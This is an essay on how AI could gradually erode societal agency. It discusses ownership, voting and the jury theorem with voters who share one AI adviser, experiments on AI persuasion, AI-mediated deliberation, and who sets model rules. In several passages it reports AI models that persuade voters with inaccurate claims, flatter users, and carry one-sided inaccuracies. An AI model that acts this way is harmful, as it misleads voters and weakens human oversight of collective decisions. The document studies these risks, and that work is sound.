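The simplest objection is that people would keep the vote. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new legal form called the A-corp, a company that AI systems run and humans own. It could be sued or fined, and everything it does could be traced to identifiable owners. Arbel and colleagues argue that humans would still vote and could regulate the AI systems and redistribute the AI systems' earnings, even though A-corps might seem a long step towards the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

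This is a serious answer for countries where elections decide who governs. Voters whose work the state no longer needs can still remove a government, provided that officials, judges and soldiers carry out the result. Those jobs are now done by people, who sometimes refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building. A government with automated security forces would not face that risk. Voting is also a weaker check on government if most voters get their advice from the same few AI models.

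*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how elections could continue but lose their effect. Attention goes to whatever looks urgent, so governments move their experts from long-term planning to the latest crisis. Officials rely on AI to keep up, get less practice at judging for themselves, and after some years can no longer tell whether its recommendations are good. Representatives still vote on those recommendations but have no real means of rejecting them.

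In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people can formally contest AI decisions and important problems get a guaranteed share of attention. Sahoo chose the equations himself, and no data from real governments supports them, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but give no reason to expect it on that schedule. He proposes budgets for long-term work that can't be diverted to crises. He would also require officials to make some decisions without an AI recommendation, because an institution that never deliberates loses the ability to do it.

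A second objection is that people can own the machines. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from many copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything they earned above that. People could also use AI to invest on their behalf. On this view, humans would still have the money, so companies would keep making what humans want.

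But most people own very little. The richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households own, and Davidson himself says the result would be a strong concentration of economic power. A public fund like Norway's would spread the income more widely, though its payments would depend on politics. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it to about half the amount set by the formula, and the state's supreme court later ruled that residents had no right to the full amount unless the legislature voted for it. If the state stopped paying, people whose labour has no market value could not support themselves by going back to work, as a worker who loses her savings can.

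Legal ownership may also bring less control than it seems to. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of His Majesty, but his control is formal at most, since he has no say in how the government spends it. Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues' argument use this case to show that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it. The case fits badly in one respect, because English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, not through a gradual process that nobody noticed.

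A third objection is that AI systems loyal to their users would warn them and act for them. Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and heads of AI companies could gradually lose power if each had a truthful adviser far more capable than any human. There are only a few dozen such people, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements and keep them. He adds that a slow process leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to AI systems that are wiser and better motivated than people might be good. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, a future in which all humans lose power is about ten times less likely than one in which a few people hold nearly all of it or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

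One reply is that calling an AI "aligned" leaves open whom or what it serves. A ministry's AI could obey the minister personally, which would make her far more powerful than any minister is now. Or it could serve the ministry's official purposes, in which case she might just sign whatever it produced. A loyal assistant also gives most people advice but no leverage, just as an honest lawyer can tell a client that he has no case. Davidson tries to build the strongest version of the argument he is criticising. He imagines a world with about twenty leading AI companies, where people come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. The few who insist on the truth deploy AI more slowly and fall behind everyone else. He found this more convincing than he had expected.

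Much of this dispute doesn't matter for societal agency. Davidson and his critics disagree about whether *all* humans would lose power, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about the survival of the species. But by the three tests, a country has already lost its societal agency if forty people own the AI and the other sixty million have no way to overrule them. Davidson thinks this kind of outcome is more likely than all humans losing power.

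The last objection is that institutions have outlived losses of leverage before. The United States stopped conscripting soldiers in 1973, and young men kept the vote. Pensioners are an even better example, because governments court them though they no longer work. But both groups lived among others whom the state still needed. Workers support pensions partly because their parents draw them and partly because they will be old themselves. If nearly everyone lost leverage at once, no group of needed people would be left to defend the rest. These precedents do show that habits and laws can protect people long after the original reason for them has weakened, and a society would need that time to build stronger protections.

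### Richer and freer with less say

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future and still be prosperous. The last row of the strike table shows the same distinction between wealth and leverage, which can also be seen in a single person's life.

Suppose that in 2045 Ruth, who once wrote to her council about a forest, receives $80,000 a year from a national AI fund and no longer has to work. She paints, travels and has left a marriage she could not afford to leave before. She sets her own goals, would stand by them if she knew how she came to have them, and changes them when she likes. By the three tests of individual agency, she has more agency than she did in 2026.

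Then the land agency decides to clear the forest after all. Ruth objects, and so do most people in the town. The agency's AI system reads all the objections in a second, answers each one courteously and recommends going ahead. The council approves the recommendation, as it has every other one for ten years. Councillors could vote no, so the residents still have formal control of the forest. They lack effective control because no councillor understands the plan well enough to write a different one, and the council no longer employs anyone who does.

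Ruth may hardly mind, because she has lost a small share in one decision and gained the freedom to spend her days as she likes. Millions of people could each accept the same trade for good reasons, and together give up their say over everything they decide in common. Individual agency can therefore rise while societal agency falls, and people might not resist the change.

Ruth's freedom depends on a payment she cannot defend. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, even if the master never interferes, because he could at any time. Ruth has no master in that sense, but somebody or something decides each year whether the fund will pay her. If the payments stopped, she could not strike or readily find work, and the councillors who might have spoken for her no longer know how to refuse a recommendation. She has real individual agency while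 the payments continue, but without societal agency she has no means of protecting it.

Not everyone would call Ruth's situation a loss. If the AI system does choose better than the council did, the town gets better decisions and Ruth gets her time back, and Davidson thinks that refusing such a bargain could be a grave mistake. Whether the town has lost its agency depends on whether it could take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that delegation alone does not prove disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions able to change the arrangement. A town can delegate its land-use planning to an AI system and still be able to take it back if it keeps three planners who could take over next month. Ruth's town no longer has that option because it has let its last planner go.

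### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to watch for such losses and suggest what to measure. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the major corporate decisions AI systems make and the money these systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they suggest measuring what proportion of widely consumed content is created mainly by AI and how common close relationships with AI have become. For the state, they suggest examining AI's role in lawmaking, the courts and the security forces, and whether legislation is growing too complex for people to follow without AI.

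These figures would be useful, and statistical offices could start collecting some of them now. But most of them measure how much AI does, not how much say people have. If AI produced 90% of a country's output while voters set the rules and could change them, nearly every indicator would signal danger even though voters had lost none of their say. An AI share of GDP would also be hard to calculate, because national accounts record AI as software, equipment and company profits.

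*Memetic Capture* (2026) shows what happens when somebody tries to turn the cultural measures into a formula. It proposes an index of human influence over culture with four parts. The production part starts from 1 and subtracts AI's share of output in each field, weighted by the importance of the field. With invented figures, if AI makes 80% of the music, 40% of the news and 10% of the novels, and the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is:

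1 − (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.54

That is easy to compute once someone has chosen the weights. The participation part compares the time people spend with one another to the time they spend with AI, so Martin's evenings with ChatGPT would lower it slightly.

The other two parts show how an index can miss what it is meant to measure. The selection part counts recommendations that a human oversees, meaning that someone has the authority to override the algorithm and does so at some minimum rate. An editor who rejects one item in twenty at random would pass, while one who reads everything carefully and finds little to reject might fail. The diversity part uses entropy, a measure of variety, and gives full marks whenever AI-generated culture is at least as varied as human culture was. A single company could earn full marks by filling every language and style with its own output,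 even if nobody else had any influence over that output.

A more direct measure is how often governments do what people want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page compared opinion polls with what the US government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the preferences of the rich and organised interest groups, they found that the average citizen's preferences made almost no difference. However, critics found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine-tenths of those questions, and that when they disagreed, each side got its way about half the time. Even with twenty years of data, researchers could not settle how much influence ordinary Americans had before AI. A future decline will be hard to prove without a baseline, which is a good reason to start measuring early.

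Such studies would still miss the problem in Ruth's town, where policy might follow opinion closely for years because the AI system gave people what they asked for. People there would learn whether they could change course only by trying. Hospitals test their emergency generators by switching off the mains, and a government could do something similar with AI. Once a year, a tax office or planning department could work without its AI systems for a week while an independent auditor recorded what its staff could still do. After a vote against an AI recommendation, citizens could also check whether the agency carried out their decision and how long it took. Neither exercise would produce a single number for human influence, but unlike AI's share of GDP, they would test whether decisions are binding and whether people can reverse them.

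## Elections when many voters consult the same AI models

The residents of Ruth's town could still vote out a council that approves everything its AI system recommends. But first they would have to judge whether the recommendations were bad, and many residents might ask the same AI model to do so. Each resident could then be better informed than before, while the electorate as a whole made more mistakes.

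### 1,001 voters and one model

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a result now known as the *Condorcet jury theorem*. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and almost certain to be right in a huge one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the truth.

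Suppose 1,001 voters must decide whether a proposed barrier would protect their town from floods, and each has a 55% chance of being right. On average, 551 will be right, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer are right, which is more than three standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose they all ask one AI model, which is right about such questions 70% of the time, and vote as it advises. Each voter's accuracy rises from 55% to 70%. But the voters are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is also right only 70% of the time.

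The majority does worse even if only some voters follow the model:

| Voters who follow the model | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 200 | 70% |
| 1,001 | 70% |

With 100 followers, the majority is almost certain to be right when the model is. When the model is wrong, 501 of the other 901 voters must be right to outvote its followers. On average only 496 are, so this happens about 37% of the time:

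0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.37 ≈ 0.81

In a large country the change is more abrupt. If a share *f* of voters follows the model and the model is wrong, about 0.55 × (1 − *f*) of all votes are right. That is more than half only if *f* is below about 9.1%. Among ten million voters, the majority would almost always be right if 8% followed the model, but right only 70% of the time if 10% did.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, extends this limit to votes with more than two options and voters of unequal skill. He shows that if the shared adviser is only as skilled as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the chance that a voter follows the adviser. In the example, a chance of 9.1% gives a correlation of 0.008, which a pollster could easily miss. Stronger correlations remove most of the benefit of having many voters. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of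 0.1, the vote share of a thousand people is about as stable as that of ten independent voters.

A voter who wants to be right still has good reason to follow the model, because it is right 70% of the time and the voter alone is right 55% of the time. If the model were right 99% of the time, it would do little harm. The danger is a model that is good enough for people to rely on but wrong much more often than a majority of independent voters would be.

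### Newspapers, parties and matters of value

Real voters have never been independent, because they read the same newspapers, belong to the same parties and learn the same history at school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that even a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent, because voters who never speak to one another can still rely on the same misleading evidence. If the shared evidence is misleading a fifth of the time, even an enormous electorate will be wrong about a fifth of the time. The 99.9% figure is therefore an ideal, and the fair comparison is between AI models and the sources people used before.

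Shared sources do much less damage when they disagree. Six hundred voters split evenly between two opposed newspapers do less harm than 100 who all follow one model. Suppose that 300 of the 1,001 voters always follow a left-wing newspaper and 300 a right-wing one, and the papers take opposite sides on the barrier. Those 600 votes cancel out, and the remaining 401 voters, each right 55% of the time, still give the town the right answer about 98% of the time.

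A newspaper that switches its support to another party can have an effect similar to that of a single AI model consulted by many voters. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz (2009) studied British papers that switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election, and estimated that the switch persuaded 10% to 25% of their readers to vote Labour. Those readers, though, could see from the front page which party their paper supported.

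The example also assumes that everyone is equally skilled, but the result is nearly the same if the model's followers know little about floods. If those 100 people would otherwise have guessed at random, the majority would have been right 99.8% of the time, because random guesses mostly cancel out. When they follow the model instead, the figure still falls to 81%.

The jury theorem's most contentious assumption is that there is a right answer. Whether the barrier would hold back a flood is a question of fact, but whether it is worth spoiling the view of the river depends on what people value. Philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have correct answers. If these questions have none, the theorem does not apply to them, and the result should be judged by whether it reflects what the voters want.

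A shared adviser can be powerful in those votes too. Suppose 901 people vote at random, as in Penrose's calculation, and the other 100 always vote as one model suggests. The 100 decide the outcome 99.9% of the time, because the margin among the other 901 is almost never as large as 100. Real voters don't choose at random, and in a lopsided vote the 100 would make no difference. But in a close vote, the company that shapes the model's answer could have more influence than any resident.

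### How many people ask, and how similar the answers are

In a survey of 2,499 British adults, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that up to 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2025), which covered 48 countries and territories, 7% of people and 15% of those under 25 used chatbots for news each week. Use has probably grown since. The British figure is already higher than the 9.1% in the example, but asking a chatbot about a party's tax plans is very different from voting as it advises.

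Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested how four chatbots would advise invented voters whose views matched particular parties. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA first, though together those parties won only 46 of the 150 seats. The chatbots rarely recommended some centrist parties, even to voters who shared those parties' positions, so their mistakes would not have cancelled out across voters.

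American tests have had similar results. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024) reports that all 18 models tested leaned towards Joe Biden when asked to choose between him and Donald Trump. Companies have since replaced those models, and forced choices are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that models' political answers change when researchers reword a question or let the model answer freely. Sycophancy might also keep models from giving all voters the same answers, since a model that agrees with everyone leaves each person's existing errors uncorrected.

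Models can share factual errors as well as political leanings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Competition between AI companies may not restore the independence of voters' judgments. If the 1,001 voters each followed one of three models, in equal numbers, and the models were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right 78% of the time, still far below 99.9%. If the models tended to make the same mistakes, that figure would fall back towards 70%.

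### Experiments on AI persuasion

An AI model can also change votes when a campaign instructs it to. Two large studies of this appeared in December 2025. In one, described in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two main candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the American experiment had more than 2,300 participants, who gave their preferences on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of political advertisements in earlier elections. A model arguing for Trump moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

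The other study, led by Kobi Hackenburg, covered 19 language models, eight persuasive strategies and about 700 British political issues in some 77,000 surveys (*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*). According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025), both research teams concluded that the models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and that the most persuasive models were also less accurate.

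Unlike the two studies above, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

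| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Even after this coaching, none of them did better than the AI's average.

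The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour. But a conversation that changes opinions may not change behaviour, and Hackenburg and colleagues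 cite evidence that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act politically.

Most of the effect on opinions wears off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. A single conversation in the spring would therefore matter little in an autumn election, but one in the final week, or one every week, could matter more.

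Researchers measured all of these effects in paid volunteers who gave the conversation their attention. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants knew the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia (2025)). A campaign would have a harder time getting voters to talk to its chatbot. If both sides used equally good models, much of their influence would cancel out, like that of the two newspapers.

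### Persuasion a voter would stand by

A voter whom an AI model persuades can still pass the endorsement test, for example if the model correctly showed her that the barrier in a neighbouring town had worked. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. The model's arguments were largely accurate, as a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of its claims as true.

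Luettgau and colleagues found that people learned as much about political issues from a chatbot as from searching the internet. A chatbot may be a better source for many voters than the leaflets and rumours it replaces.

Persuasion by false claims fails the endorsement test, but voters may not notice when it happens. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

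Errors can also favour one side. Two researchers quoted by Nature Asia say that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what the models "know" and spread "uneven inaccuracies", even when the models are instructed to stay truthful. If models make more false claims for one party than for another, voters as a group will shift toward that party, much as they would if they all followed one mistaken model.

Accurate claims can also mislead. Suppose a construction firm pays for a chatbot that gives voters 30 true facts in favour of the flood barrier and leaves out the two strongest facts against it. Some voters would want to reconsider if they learned who had paid and what was missing, while others would say that every advertiser does the same. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot adapting its arguments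 to them to change their minds. It reports that people judge political outreach more harshly both when it aims to persuade and when an AI does it.

Labels may not be enough to protect voters from AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Researchers could test how much AI persuasion voters would accept by having participants talk with an AI, then showing them who sponsored it, what instructions it was given and a fact-check of its claims, and asking for their opinion again. If participants kept their changed opinions, it would be hard to call the persuasion manipulation.

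### AI that helps groups agree

AI can also help voters learn from one another. The best-known early attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these rankings to pick a winner in a simulated election, then revised the winning statement after members criticised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

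Since then, organisers have used AI in larger public consultations. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in an online consultation about its next 25 years. They proposed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them, and Google's AI tools sorted and summarised the results. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. But the participants were self-selected, the votes were not binding, and people agree more easily that a town needs more restaurants than on who should pay for a road. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell how much the AI added.

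People may be reluctant to join discussions run by AI. In a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found that participants were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. A town that used AI to involve more people in its decisions could end up hearing mainly from those who like AI.

*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook that makes a broader case for AI in public debate. In one chapter, Serge Sharoff argues that debates favour people who know the right vocabulary, and that AI could help others turn their experience into arguments. For example, a woman whose cellar has flooded three times may know more about the river than the council's consultant but not know how to write a formal objection.

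Mediation makes votes less independent, as any discussion does, but its effect differs from that of a shared adviser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion makes people's evidence more alike while giving each person more of it. In the flood vote, everyone would learn about the woman's cellar. The risk is that a mediator leaves something out. If it summarises 8,000 comments and drops hers, people who read only the summary won't notice the omission, so outsiders need to be able to compare the summaries with the comments.

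### How companies set the rules now

An AI model's answers to political questions depend on its developer's choices, including what data to train it on and what instructions to give it. OpenAI publishes its rules for its models' behaviour in its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for Claude. Staff at the two companies write these documents and can change them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, then trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some of its models' rules in response. Each company decided what to ask and which answers to adopt.

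A single change to an AI model can affect all its conversations at once. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was so crude. They would be much less likely to notice a change that made a model describe one party's tax policy slightly more favourably.

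Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns have equal access to the best models, the companies supplying those models could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Such a company might never have to win an open argument, which is close to Lukes's third face of power. Government control of the models has a drawback too, because the politicians who set the rules would also be standing for election.

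### Putting the rules to a vote

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose that the people an AI system affects should help decide how developers build it. They draw on *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and identify matters that people could decide at each stage:

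| Stage | What people could decide | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Whether to allow a use of AI, and how biased or inaccurate the system may be | A yes-or-no vote, or the median of the limits that people propose |
| Data | Which kinds of text to include, and in what proportions | Methods that divide a total according to people's preferences |
| Labels | How to label examples when the people labelling them disagree | Majority vote, or a label that records the disagreement |
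| Design | How much energy the system may use, and how explainable it must be | A vote among workable designs, or a veto over the worst |
| Values | Which principles go into the model's constitution | An election with several winners |
| Use | Which sources the system may consult when it answers | A division like that for training data |

The method of counting votes can matter as much as the right to vote. If a constitution has room for ten principles, and 60% of people support one set of ten while 40% support another, choosing the ten most popular principles gives the majority all ten. A proportional method gives the majority six and the minority four. The mixed constitution is fairer, but its principles may contradict one another, as the tenants' committee's majority judgments did.

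Under some voting methods, people can get a worse result by voting than by not voting. Suppose 100 people use an instant runoff to decide how a model should respond when someone asks whom to vote for. An instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice.

| Voters | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 3rd choice |
|---|---|---|---|
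| 39 | Recommend a party | Give both sides | Refuse |
| 15 | Give both sides | Recommend a party | Refuse |
| 14 | Give both sides | Refuse | Recommend a party |
| 32 | Refuse | Give both sides | Recommend a party |

"Give both sides" has the fewest first choices, 29, and is eliminated first. "Recommend a party" then beats "refuse" by 54 to 46, which is the worst result for the 32 people who wanted the model to refuse. If five of those 32 had not voted, "refuse" would have been eliminated first with 27 votes, and "give both sides" would have won by 56 to 39. Social choice theorists call this the *no-show paradox*, because the five helped bring about the outcome they liked least by voting. Bachmann and colleagues want developers to measure how often an AI system that takes account of people's preferences leaves them worse off for having stated them.

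A decision procedure could pass a test of fairness without giving anyone a say. The *anonymity* condition requires a procedure to treat all voters alike, and a model that ignores everyone's preferences meets this condition.

The harder problems are political. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who should have a vote. For a chatbot used in a hundred countries, one vote per user would exclude people who don't use it but whose elections it affects, while one vote per person would give the largest countries the most influence over everyone's political advice. Few people have opinions about model design, and a company could reject the opinions they do have as technically impossible. The proposal suggests citizens' councils with expert advisers to help with this, but it doesn't include a way to make a company obey the rules people choose. Without a law or contract to enforce it, a vote on a model's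 constitution would be advisory, like the vote in Joliet on data centres.

### Better products and less say

In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) argue that users can get a better product while losing the ability to change its rules. Their clearest example is the spam filter. In the early days of email, volunteers maintained public lists of computers that sent spam. Anyone who ran a mail server could use the lists, and people argued openly about who belonged on them. As spammers became more sophisticated, large providers such as Google switched to filters that learn from their own users' messages. Inboxes now contain much less spam. But the providers don't explain why their filters block a message, and an industry group that meets in private sets the standards that senders must meet.

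Each user is better off, but the people who used to debate the rules no longer have anywhere to do it. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that better technology explains much of this change, and that their cases cannot show whether clean inboxes required the loss of public control. Ad blockers suggest that public control and benefits to users don't always conflict. Google restricted what ad blockers can do in Chrome, citing security and speed, but Firefox kept the older system, and a blocker that relies on volunteers' public lists still works fully there.

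From these and other cases, they derive three conditions under which people can challenge a technology's rules. Outsiders must be able to see what the technology does, and people must have some infrastructure that the company doesn't control and a formal way to contest decisions. The first two conditions partly hold for AI models' political answers. The Dutch regulator could test the chatbots without the companies' help, although nobody outside the companies can see what the models tell millions of users in private. People can also run open models on their own computers, but few voters will. There is hardly any formal way to contest an answer. A party that chatbots rarely recommend can complain to the companies but has no general right to a hearing.

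The same pattern may be forming for AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Most major developers have adopted the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other services. The foundation that oversees it lets anyone propose changes, but its board consists of companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with no seats for users' organisations. Gamba and colleagues think these arrangements are still new enough to change. They recommend giving users' representatives a formal role and letting people challenge decisions that harm users. They do not say how to settle conflicts between users, the problem Bachmann and colleagues address.

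The freedom to switch models, which companies can cite in defense of a model's rules, protects individual choice but does little for a society whose voters share an adviser. In the flood vote, a resident who stops using the model while everyone else keeps following it lowers her own chance of being right from 70% to 55%, and the majority's chance stays at 70%.
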